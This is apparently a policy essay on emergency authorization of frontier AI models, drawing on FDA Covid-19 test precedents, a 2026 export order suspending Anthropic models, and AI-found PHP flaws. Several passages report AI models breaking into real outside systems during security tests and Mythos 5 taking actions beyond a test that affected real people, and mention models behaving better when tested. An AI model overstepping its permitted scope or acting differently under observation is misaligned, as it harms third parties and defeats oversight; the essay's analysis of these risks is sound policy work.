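One customer, the startup Legion LegalTech, sued the US government, arguing that each day without Fable was eroding its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). It dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so that lawsuit will not settle whether the order was legal. A company that depends on a three-day-old model to survive has taken a large risk, but customers who had switched more cautiously also lost access without warning.

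Some foreign governments had been using Mythos to strengthen their computer security, and Semafor reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that the United States made Anthropic do to American allies what a government memo says no vendor should be able to do to the United States. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and says it undercuts global safety and governance.

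The harm to users would have been worse if Fable had been in service for a year. It would also have been worse without Opus 4.8, which stayed available and could take over much of the work.

### Legal authority and unstated criteria

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license. Kessler told the committee that such a letter does not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. This is partly why the order could go out in a day.

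The order's legality is unsettled. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. The harder question is whether someone who uses a hosted model receives an export at all. The user gets answers but never sees the model's weights, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which it would hardly have needed if the law already clearly covered such access.

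On June 18, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria would govern the return of access. The FDA had publicly answered most of the equivalent questions when it revoked Chembio's authorization.

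Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, written by an export lawyer, gives the strongest published defense of the order's speed. It argues that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a cybersecurity researcher who said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

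Withdrawing a model before deciding the merits is a sound rule for the first day or two, when nobody can be sure how bad a jailbreak is. The rule works only if the government then decides promptly and against a known standard. In June it set no date for a decision and named no standard.

Two think tanks that usually disagree about regulation both made this complaint. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) writes that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Cato opposes an "FDA for AI", but Londoño thinks the current practice may be worse because a formal agency would at least have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasoning and allow appeals. He wants Congress to pass a statute that covers only significant risks and puts firm checks on regulators.

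*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that a president who can approve models in secret could favor a company in which he has invested, or give one political party early access before an election. It proposes that Congress set requirements for frontier models, and could accept a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The Center for American Progress would give the government more power over developers than Londoño would, but with closer supervision of how the government uses it.

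The Center for American Progress also reports that in early August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for but declined to publish it.

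## Whether the case for emergency authorization carries over to AI

The orders of June 2026 took AI models out of use. In another crisis, officials might want the reverse: to bring a model into use before anyone has finished testing it, as the FDA did with Covid-19 tests. The argument for allowing this has four premises:

1. In some crises, delay costs more than error.
2. Developers and regulators can gather enough evidence quickly.
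3. Someone will notice failures once the product is in use.
4. The regulator can take back its permission before the harm is large.

The premises depend on one another, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the emergency route brings a product into use 60 days early, and a good product does 100 units of good a day. One in five products that enter this way is bad, and a full review would have stopped it. The expected benefit is 80% of 6,000 units, or 4,800. A bad product does 200 units of harm a day until someone withdraws it. If withdrawal takes 30 days, the expected harm is 20% of 6,000, or 1,200, and early use is clearly worth it. At 120 days the two sides are equal, and at 300 days the harm is 12,000. In general, early use pays when

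(1 − p) × b × t > p × h × w

where p is the chance that the product is bad, b the daily benefit of a good one, t the days saved, h the daily harm of a bad one and w the days until withdrawal. Better evidence lowers p, while detection and withdrawal together determine w. Harm that comes all at once does not shrink with w, however fast the regulator acts.

### Whether delay costs more than error

For PCR tests, delay was the greater danger in February 2020 but not by the fall, when the FDA had authorized hundreds of them. Delay was less dangerous for antibody tests, since researchers needed only a few reviewed kits. So whether delay is the greater danger in an emergency depends on the product and on what else is available at the time.

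The best recent case for AI comes from software security. PHP, a programming language, runs on roughly 70% of the websites whose server language is known. On October 21, 2026, its developers released fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. In the more serious one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment left incomplete data that PHP later treated as valid.

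A PHP developer had found the first signs of this flaw in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team worked out several possible fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many outside extensions. The work stalled and restarted for months because the team decided by consensus, feared shipping the wrong fix, and knew of no way to exploit the flaw. The foundation, which funds much of PHP's development, calls the delay "a structural failure".

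AI-assisted audits then showed how bad the flaw was:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 30 | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| August 11 | Calif reports a way to take over servers, and OpenAI separately reports the same underlying fault |
| August 24 | Wiz, another security firm, reports further ways to attack |
| October 20 | Details leak online shortly before the planned release |
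| October 21 | PHP's developers release the fixes |

According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws*, Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit that OpenAI paid for. After the leak, the US National Security Agency told organizations to install the fixes immediately or disconnect vulnerable systems. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Japanese banks and governments from Australia to the Netherlands took sites down.

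Attackers did little damage in the first week. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, found dozens of experts who knew of no successful attack and thought that most published attack code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. By October 28, the security firm GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts against its sensors and two successes, both on servers it ran as vulnerable targets (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, still asked whether defenders had overreacted. The low damage does not settle that question, because the patching and the disconnections may have kept it low. Haste also left a fix incomplete. A month after the release, PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws, one of which came from that October fix, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical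 RCE Vulnerabilities*.

The PHP case supports the premise that delay can do more harm than error. The security team spent about two years avoiding a wrong fix while most of the web ran on the flawed code. But the case supports emergency authorization of AI much less, because GPT-5.6 had been public since July 9 and nobody was waiting for permission to use a model. The fix took 71 days after Calif's report because PHP had few people who understood that part of the code, and the foundation stresses that "a person makes every call and works on every patch". Faster approval of AI would not have given PHP more people with that knowledge.

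A licensing law could still have done harm here. If it had kept GPT-5.6 off the market until the end of the year, Calif could not have used it in July. OpenAI would probably have found the fault anyway, since it reported the same one on the same day, but a model's developer might never look for faults in a less prominent program than PHP. The delay would have hurt outside defenders, a small and identifiable group. A regulator could give them early access without releasing the model to everyone.

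There is also a good reason not to release it to everyone. Three teams found the same underlying fault within two weeks, so an attacker with the same model could probably have found it too. A Covid-19 test that works well harms almost nobody, but a model that is good at finding flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Releasing it early can therefore add to the harm in the arithmetic above, even when the model works as its developer promised.

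### Whether enough evidence can come quickly

The maker of a Covid-19 test claims one thing, that the test can tell samples with the virus or antibodies from samples without them. A laboratory can check this against samples whose status it already knows. The National Cancer Institute needed only 110 blood samples to identify the worst antibody kits. But many makers ran their own studies poorly, so the 2020 record supports relying on quick evidence only when someone other than the seller checks it.

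A general-purpose model has no single claim to check, because people use it for tasks as different as writing software, summarizing medical records and planning purchases, and it can go wrong differently in each. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, contrast this with medicines, where reviewers know most of what can go wrong and where to look for it. Liver damage, for instance, has established measurements and known rates. For AI, they distinguish cases where experts can list the possible harms but cannot estimate their probabilities from cases where experts cannot even list the harms.

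A common way to test a model is red-teaming, in which people attack it to find its weaknesses. Carpenter and Ezell point out that testers tend to look for problems they have already imagined. They compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

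AI regulation also lacks settled terms, whereas the FDA in 2020 had an established definition of sensitivity. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's regulatory blueprint, notes that the field has no agreed way to measure loss of control over a model, or even its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The blueprint relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it.

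AI models are easier to test than diagnostics were in one respect. Blood from recovered patients was scarce in the spring of 2020, whereas a tester can put millions of questions to a model in days. It is harder to know which questions to ask. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails fewer than once in a million requests, a tester needs about three million requests without a failure, drawn at random from the requests that real users will make. Nobody has such a sample before release, and attackers deliberately choose requests that are likely to make the model fail.

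The comparison with diagnostic tests holds much better when an AI model is authorized for one narrow use. Suppose a regulator let the staff of certain organizations use a model only to search their own code for security flaws. This use has a reference standard for positive results, because an engineer can try to reproduce each flaw the model reports. PHP's security team already checks reports this way. Between July 1 and mid-October, it published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A false alarm wastes an engineer's time, which is much less harmful than a false positive antibody result that persuades someone to stop taking precautions.

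Missed flaws are harder to measure because nobody knows how many are left in a program. The foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but it credits later reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with revealing the full danger. Testers could plant known flaws in code and count how many a model finds, but this would have the same weakness as the contrived samples used in 2020, because whoever plants a flaw also decides how hard it is to find.

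Authorizing a model for a narrow use also does not limit what the model can do. Antibody kits could only detect antibodies, even when people misused them as proof of immunity, whereas a model that can search its user's code for flaws can also search anyone else's. Restricting the use therefore helps only if the regulator also restricts who can use the model and what the model can access. Software built for a single purpose avoids this problem, but the AI devices that the FDA authorized during the pandemic show that a narrow purpose does not guarantee good evidence.

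### Whether anyone would notice a failure

In 2020 the FDA found bad tests by looking for them, and rarely through complaints. A false test result looks like a true one, and a model's mistakes often look like correct answers. Someone who asks a model for advice because they lack the knowledge themselves will have trouble noticing when the advice is wrong.

The more serious worry about frontier models is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that severe hidden misalignment in its own models was very unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models, an alignment assessment, and experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly. It acknowledged that the models might have stronger covert abilities or recognize tests more often than it believed, and that their behavior might change suddenly as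 they grew larger.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed that argument for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

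If a model is safe mainly because it cannot yet do much damage, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and in a crisis officials will want the most capable one. There is also a limit to what fast testing could achieve. Anthropic had far more time and access than an emergency reviewer would have, and METR still thought Anthropic's evidence fell short.

The review was thinner than the government's evaluation of antibody kits. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. This was more like an FDA reviewer reading a maker's application than a laboratory running the maker's kit. METR had much wider access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerned models that speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the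 risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning, and such a threshold is of little use in a crisis if experts cannot agree on whether it has been crossed.

Monitoring a model in use can catch some failures but miss others, especially if the model or its user is trying to avoid detection.

AI developers do have a record of what their products did, which the FDA lacked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed a fourth, from January 2026, because it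 left out a set of transcripts. Staff came across the omitted transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Test makers could not have searched their past results this way, because paper test strips keep no log. The search also shows that records are of little use to someone who doesn't know where to look. The company held the full record of a break-in at a real organization but did not notice it for about seven months. An outside regulator would have depended on the company to search, and for an open-weight model running on someone else's computer, there may be no record to search.

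### Whether permission can be taken back in time

The recall of Chembio's kits stayed open for more than a year after the FDA revoked their authorization, and no one could take back the results patients had already received.

A provider can withdraw a hosted model much faster than a test kit can be withdrawn, as the same-day shutdown of Fable 5 showed, but users keep whatever they have already made with it. An open-weight model is harder to withdraw than a test kit, because people can keep using the model file after the supply of a kit would have run out. Carpenter and Ezell add that the people who run open-weight models are hard to supervise, since they usually have no compliance staff or reporting duties.

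The difference matters most for misuse. If a hospital ran an open-weight model under an emergency authorization and the model gave bad advice, ending the authorization would work well enough, because the hospital, like Chembio's customers, would have no reason to keep using a bad product. People who wanted the model's help to attack others, though, would keep their copies. An emergency authorization could therefore sensibly cover a hospital's or an agency's use of an open-weight model that is already public, but it would be the wrong way to approve publishing the weights.

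Withdrawing authorization quickly is also less useful when a system acts by itself. A Covid-19 test only reports a result, and a doctor, an employer or the patient then decides what to do, which usually leaves hours or days for someone to question it. An AI agent can take many steps before anyone reviews them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a government test of Mythos 5 in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. Even a regulator who could shut the model down instantly would have learned of these actions only after they happened.

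The rate of one run in five does not apply to ordinary use, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately turned on internet access and the model ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. But an emergency might well call for a model with fewer safeguards, because the safeguards that restrict attackers also restrict defenders. For that reason, the partners who received Mythos 5 in June got it with fewer safeguards.

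The best reply is that a regulator can limit what an AI system is allowed to do. A model that only suggests fixes resembles a diagnostic test, because an engineer has to act on its output. The comparison fails if the model can install fixes itself across a power company's network. Withdrawing authorization then cannot be the main protection, so the regulator needs better evidence before the system is used. Gathering that evidence would take up much of the time that an emergency route would save.

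### The comparison with the FDA

An emergency exception to approval makes sense only if ordinary approval does. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system that combines mandatory testing with a regulator's power to refuse the product. They identify conditions that made it workable for medicines and ask whether frontier AI meets them:

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
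| A clear thing to regulate | One molecule | Users and developers keep modifying models |
| Known, manageable firms | Sponsors register and apply | Few leading developers, but many others adapt and deploy their models |
| Ways to measure risk | Known side effects with known rates | Many harms with no measure or not yet imagined |
| Visible testing | Regulators and outside scientists see trials | Developers share some results and withhold others |
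| Visible development | Insurers and pharmacies make secret sales difficult | Large training runs need data centers that can be found, but later changes are easy to hide |

Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are that testing requirements would be hard to enforce and that AI evaluation is far from having the large samples and well-defined risks the FDA works with. They also warn that makers of new drugs the FDA approved in 2008 had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years later. This warning is especially relevant to emergency authorization, where the regulator accepts a product on the promise of better evidence later.

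This is a strong case against copying the FDA's ordinary system, but the paper does not conclude that approval regulation for AI is impossible. It notes that the American system took most of a century to build, starting with a 1906 law that let the government act against drugs only after they were on sale. Since the paper was written in 2024, the government has tested frontier models before release, though only by agreement with the developers.

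In one respect, frontier AI fits the FDA's model better than antibody tests did. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a drug company has reason to behave well because it will need the regulator's approval for its next product. Many antibody test sellers in 2020 had never sold a diagnostic and did not intend to sell another. The few leading AI developers release new models often and would need the same regulator's approval each time.

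### Free speech and legal authority

Some lawyers object to approval rules for AI on constitutional grounds. If software is speech, a law that requires a license before release is a prior restraint, the kind of speech restriction that American courts tolerate least. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) traces the argument to *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case in which a programmer challenged export rules that required him to get a license for his encryption program. The trial court agreed that his code was speech. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, the form that only a machine reads, and its ruling does not bind other courts.

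Mark and Scher support restricting dangerous AI, and they think approval rules would survive a First Amendment challenge. They think the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, which are long lists of numbers that instruct a computer but that people can't interpret. They expect courts to treat a licensing procedure for model releases as an administrative restraint, which is permissible with proper safeguards. A ban on publishing research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

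This objection also applies to an emergency authorization. Although the authorization would let a developer release a model sooner, the developer would need it only because of the underlying license requirement. If a court struck down that requirement, the emergency route would end too.

The lack of legal authority is a more immediate obstacle. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) considered three laws that a president might use to force developers to submit models for review, including the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for national defense. They concluded that none was likely to be enough. Mark and Scher agree that Congress would have to pass a new law, and they worry that federal rulemaking is too slow for AI.

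The FDA's experience partly eases the worry about speed. Congress wrote the standard for emergency authorization years before Covid-19, so the agency could authorize the CDC's test a day after receiving the complete submission, without making a new rule. A law on AI could likewise set the criteria in advance, with public consultation, and leave only decisions on particular models for the emergency. Khan sees consultation as the protection against capture, in which the best-informed companies shape the rules that bind them.

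Ball and Frazier propose a voluntary alternative in which developers would give the government's testers a model two or three weeks before general release. If the tests showed an imminent danger of serious cyberattacks, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency could draw on an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, towns and companies protect themselves. Unlike a test maker's application for emergency authorization, this plan would use the time before release to strengthen the defenses of those at risk. But it would give the government no way to stop a developer that refused to take part.

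### Political use and emergencies that never end

Emergency powers give officials wide discretion at a time when few people can check their reasoning. An administration could approve a friendly company's model on thin evidence and delay a rival's by demanding more. The law on EUAs leaves most decisions to the FDA and gives courts little room to question them, and a similar law for AI might do the same. The FDA's record gives some grounds for this concern. Its parent department barred it from requiring review of laboratory-developed tests, and members of Congress pressed for a faster release of antibody tests.

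A statute would not remove this pressure, but having no statute is worse, because favoritism is easier to spot when an agency has to apply written criteria to every applicant. The FDA had to publish its reasons for revoking Chembio's authorization, whereas the officials who restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 had no such duty and published no standard.

The fear that emergencies never end has better evidence. The declaration for Covid-19 tests will have lasted almost seven years, and test makers had little reason to seek full approval while it continued. An AI emergency could last even longer, because attackers will keep their AI tools, whereas a pandemic fades. If an official declared an emergency because criminals had powerful models, the official could never truthfully say it was over. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the number of software vulnerabilities found worldwide in 2026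 was on track to roughly double the previous year's record.

One answer is to define the emergency by an event. An emergency declared because unpatched servers are open to the PHP flaws would end once they were patched, and defenders can measure how close that is. One declared because AI has made cyberattacks easier would have no clear end. A permanent danger calls for an ordinary rule that officials can debate and revise without time pressure, however urgent the danger seemed at the start.

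### No approval, strict approval or an emergency exception

Opponents of prior approval can point to the PHP flaw, which Calif found in 12 days with a public model. Calif needed no one's permission to look for it, and warned the developers privately. No official could have known in advance that this use of the model would matter so much, and a licensing agency would have weighed the model's dangers more heavily than benefits it could not foresee. Libertarian writers, whose views Carpenter and Ezell summarize, would rely on self-regulation and lawsuits to deal with any harm.

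Lawsuits work well for harms that a victim can trace and a company can pay for. They do less about a cyberattack by an unknown criminal who used a public model, or about damage larger than the developer's assets. Carpenter and Ezell add that approval and liability can coexist, as they do for drug makers. But the argument from unforeseen benefits is a good one, and it weighs against any system that limits a model to uses a regulator has anticipated and allowed.

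OpenAI's blueprint takes a middle position, in which the government would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. A developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. Khan observes that the requirement would then constrain developers only to the extent that the agency had enough staff to keep up. The FDA's policy for PCR tests had the same flaw, because developers could sell their tests while they waited in a long queue for review. Anthropic proposed in the same month that the government should be able to block or reverse a release.

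Supporters of strict approval would allow no emergency exception, because evidence is thinnest and political pressure greatest in a crisis. The antibody tests show what happens when a regulator gives way to that pressure. Mark and Scher argue that governments usually act on a new technology after a disaster, which would be too late for an AI system more capable than people. On this view, if METR cannot rule out misalignment after months of work by Anthropic, nobody should accept a judgment made in a week.

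This argument is persuasive for public releases, because a mistake might be impossible to undo. It is less persuasive for a hosted model that a few dozen security teams use on their own code, because most of the possible harm is limited and the provider can end access within hours. Officials might not keep to a total ban on exceptions anyway. The FDA had a legal emergency route in March 2020 and still set it aside for antibody tests, because it lacked the reviewers to run it. Officials with no legal route would be under greater pressure to ignore the law.

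The main argument for writing an emergency exception in advance is that officials will make exceptions in a serious crisis anyway, and a written procedure can at least require evidence, restrict the users and record who they are. The objection is that developers would overuse an easy route. In 2020 and 2021, few makers of Covid-19 tests moved on from emergency permission to full authorization. If emergency approval for a frontier model were easier to get than ordinary approval, developers would have a strong incentive to describe each release as urgent. Limiting the exception to named users and a defined task would greatly weaken that incentive, because developers could not use it to sell the model to the public.

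## What an AI system should have to show before emergency use

Even when an emergency exception is limited to named users and a defined task, officials still have to decide what counts as an emergency, how much evidence is enough, who checks it, and who gets the system first. In 2020 the FDA settled most of these questions while tests were already on sale. A hypothetical case shows what it would take to settle them beforehand.

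Criminals are exploiting a flaw in software that 500 hospitals use, and they lock staff out of patient records wherever they get in. A developer has an AI agent that can search a hospital's network for this flaw and related ones, then write and install patches. The agent runs on the developer's servers. Nobody has finished testing it on hospital systems.

### Defining the emergency

Emergency authorization makes sense for a crisis that an AI system could relieve, whether or not AI caused it. A usable definition of an emergency would require a specific event that is causing or about to cause serious harm, reason to think a particular AI system could reduce that harm, and an end that officials can measure. The hospital attack qualifies, and the emergency ends when every affected hospital has patched or disconnected the software. A general rise in attacks on hospitals would not qualify, because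 it would have no clear end.

Under the EUA law, the health secretary declares the emergency and the FDA judges the product. An AI law should also give these two jobs to different bodies. The homeland security secretary, whose department includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could declare the hospital emergency, and a different body could judge the agent. The June executive order on frontier models is weaker on this point. The Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps set the secret benchmarks and decides which models meet them, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

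*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes limits on emergency powers to stop a model. Only senior officials in offices named by statute could issue such an order, and it would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The same rules would suit a declaration that speeds a system into use, but with a longer time limit, perhaps two weeks, because many attacks last more than three days.

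### Alternatives, users and tasks

An EUA also requires that no adequate, approved and available alternative exists. The hospitals might have several, such as a patch from the software's maker that staff can install themselves, or a public model that can find the flaw and suggest a fix. If so, the only argument for the untested agent is that it works faster. The regulator should check for alternatives again each time it lets more hospitals in, which the FDA did not do with its notification lists.

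Anthropic already applies a similar rule to its customers. Its *Cyber Verification Program* gives security professionals models with fewer safeguards, in three tiers. Applicants for the top tier, which covers testing of systems such as power grids, have to explain what they cannot do with the tier below.

The program is also an example of how to specify permitted uses and users. Each tier has a list of permitted work. Only organizations can join the two higher tiers, with limits of 75 approved users per organization in one and 25 in the other. An organization that exceeds its limit on Anthropic's developer platform loses access until it is back within the limit. The FDA's antibody policy of March 2020 was much vaguer about who could use the tests.

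The authorization would list all 500 hospitals and allow the agent to work only on each hospital's own network. Each hospital should enforce that boundary with its own network controls, since Mythos 5 sometimes acted outside its test for the UK AI Security Institute. The first authorization should also exclude equipment attached to patients. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling 'annoyance' at exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (2026) explains that systems controlling physical equipment are harder to patch than office computers because operators usually can't easily take them offline and vendors control much of the aging hardware.

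### What 300 clean trials show

The FDA's first antibody policy set neither a sample size nor a passing score. A minimum standard for the agent needs both, along with a definition of failure. Suppose a serious failure is a patch that disables a system needed for patient care, or any action outside the hospital's network. Suppose also that testers let the agent install 300 patches on replica hospital networks and see no serious failure.

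If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the "rule of three":

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a failure

An AI agent that fails once in 100 patches would still pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time. A perfect score in 300 trials therefore cannot confidently rule out failure rates below about 1%. If 500 hospitals each install 20 patches, up to about 100 of the 10,000 could cause a serious failure. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%, or 160 failures.

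The true failure rate may be far lower than 1%, but showing that takes many more trials. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes 30,000.

The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent, and both assumptions are doubtful here. A replica network is likely to be tidier than a real one, where an undocumented scanner may depend on the software that the agent is about to change. In a real attack, an intruder already on the network could plant misleading instructions in files that the agent reads. Similarly, in 2020 rapid antibody kits did well on strongly positive samples and much worse on patients in their first days of illness. And if the agent's mistakes depend mostly on how a network is arranged, 300 patches on ten replicas may provide little more evidence than ten trials. More trials on the same replicas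 would not help.

### Sign-off and staged release

The regulator can reduce the damage without new evidence about the agent, for example by requiring an engineer to approve each patch before the agent installs it. If engineers stop four out of five harmful patches, the limit of 100 falls to 20.

Another option is to start with 20 hospitals and add more only if the agent has proposed no harmful patches so far. The later stages in the table below rely only on patches proposed for real hospitals, which are better evidence than patches proposed for replicas.

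| Release | Hospitals | Patches | Highest plausible failure rate | Harmful patches proposed at that rate | Installed after sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 500 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 20 |
| Stage 1 | 20 | 400 | 1% | 4 | 0.8 |
| Stage 2 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.75% | 15 | 3 |
| Stage 3 | 380 | 7,600 | 0.125% | 9.5 | 1.9 |

Over the three stages, engineers would let through at most about six harmful patches, compared with 20 if every hospital started at once.

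The regulator has to count the patches that engineers reject as well as the ones that do damage. If the agent's true failure rate is 1%, the first stage will include at least one harmful proposal about 98% of the time, and the regulator can pause. If the regulator counts only the harmful patches that get past the engineers, the same agent would finish the first stage with a clean record about 45% of the time. A record built with engineers' sign-off doesn't justify dropping sign-off later unless it includes the rejected patches.

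The figure of four in five is a guess. A tired engineer looking at unfamiliar code at night might catch half of the harmful patches or fewer. Testers could measure the share caught by running drills that mix known bad patches with good ones. At half an hour per patch, sign-off would take about ten hours of work at each hospital. A large hospital could manage that, but a small one with no security staff could not.

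Staging can also do harm, because the attack continues while hospitals wait. Suppose attackers shut down five randomly chosen hospitals a day, and the agent protects a hospital as soon as it starts work there. If the first two stages last three days each, about 26 hospitals will go down while waiting. Staging prevents at most 14 harmful patches, so under these assumptions it does more harm than good. With one-day stages, about nine hospitals will go down while waiting.

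The better reason to release in stages is that the replica trials might be badly wrong. If the agent failed on 10% of patches in real hospitals, releasing it to all 500 at once would install about 200 harmful patches, even with sign-off. Starting with 20 hospitals would let engineers see the problem within hours. The first stage should therefore last only as long as engineers need to notice a failure.

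### Logs and reports

The FDA could identify almost no reports about the unreviewed tests it tolerated, and it did not know how many times they had been used, so it could not have calculated a failure rate. An agent can record every patch it proposes, and engineers can record each patch they reject or reverse, which gives the regulator both the number of failures and the total number of patches.

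The developer and the hospitals should be required to report serious failures from the first day. A hospital should report a serious failure within hours, and the regulator should then warn the other hospitals using the system. The developer and the hospital should each keep a copy of the logs off the hospital's network, where attackers cannot erase them. The reports may be able to go to the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the White House ordered the Treasury secretary in June to form with industry. Its job is to check reported vulnerabilities and coordinate the release of patches.

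Contracts can keep organizations from warning others about urgent risks. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic's early-access program for defenders began with confidentiality agreements, which the company relaxed in May 2026. Representative Josh Gottheimer had objected that no contract should restrict an organization from warning others about urgent cyber risks, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*. An emergency authorization should override any such clause.

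### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the closest real case to a limited emergency release, although no law required it. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and promised a public report within 90 days.

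The first results came on May 22, in an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself:

| Step in the open-source scan, high or critical flaws | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
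| Of those, assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched by May 22 | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the assessing, so the 90.6% figure is better evidence than a developer's own score. The figure applies to all 6,202 flaws only if the firms assessed a typical sample. The model also overrated severity in more than a quarter of cases. At the hospitals, an agent that had an error rate of nearly one in ten and acted without sign-off would regularly change working software to fix flaws that did not exist.

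Only 75 of the 530 reported flaws had a known patch, partly because most reports were recent and some fixes go unannounced. Anthropic also found that people could not check and repair flaws as fast as the model found them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The hospital agent would speed up repairs by installing fixes itself, which is also the most dangerous part of the job. Anthropic's update does not include the number of patches that broke something, the figure a regulator would need most.

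In October, Anthropic started another program for power grids, water utilities and similar infrastructure. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) notes that it was unclear how participating companies would test and install fixes without disrupting service.

### Who chooses the first users

Early access is valuable, and people who did not get it complained. Nextgov/FCW reports that at roundtables and listening sessions in the spring, representatives of industrial control system suppliers expressed frustration that Glasswing had at first left them out. In HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, a former CISA employee wrote that the program left regional hospitals, small water utilities and rural electric cooperatives "entirely unserved", though they have the most to gain. Dialectica reports that Sebastian Mallaby of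 the Council on Foreign Relations thinks it is untenable for a private company to decide who gets access.

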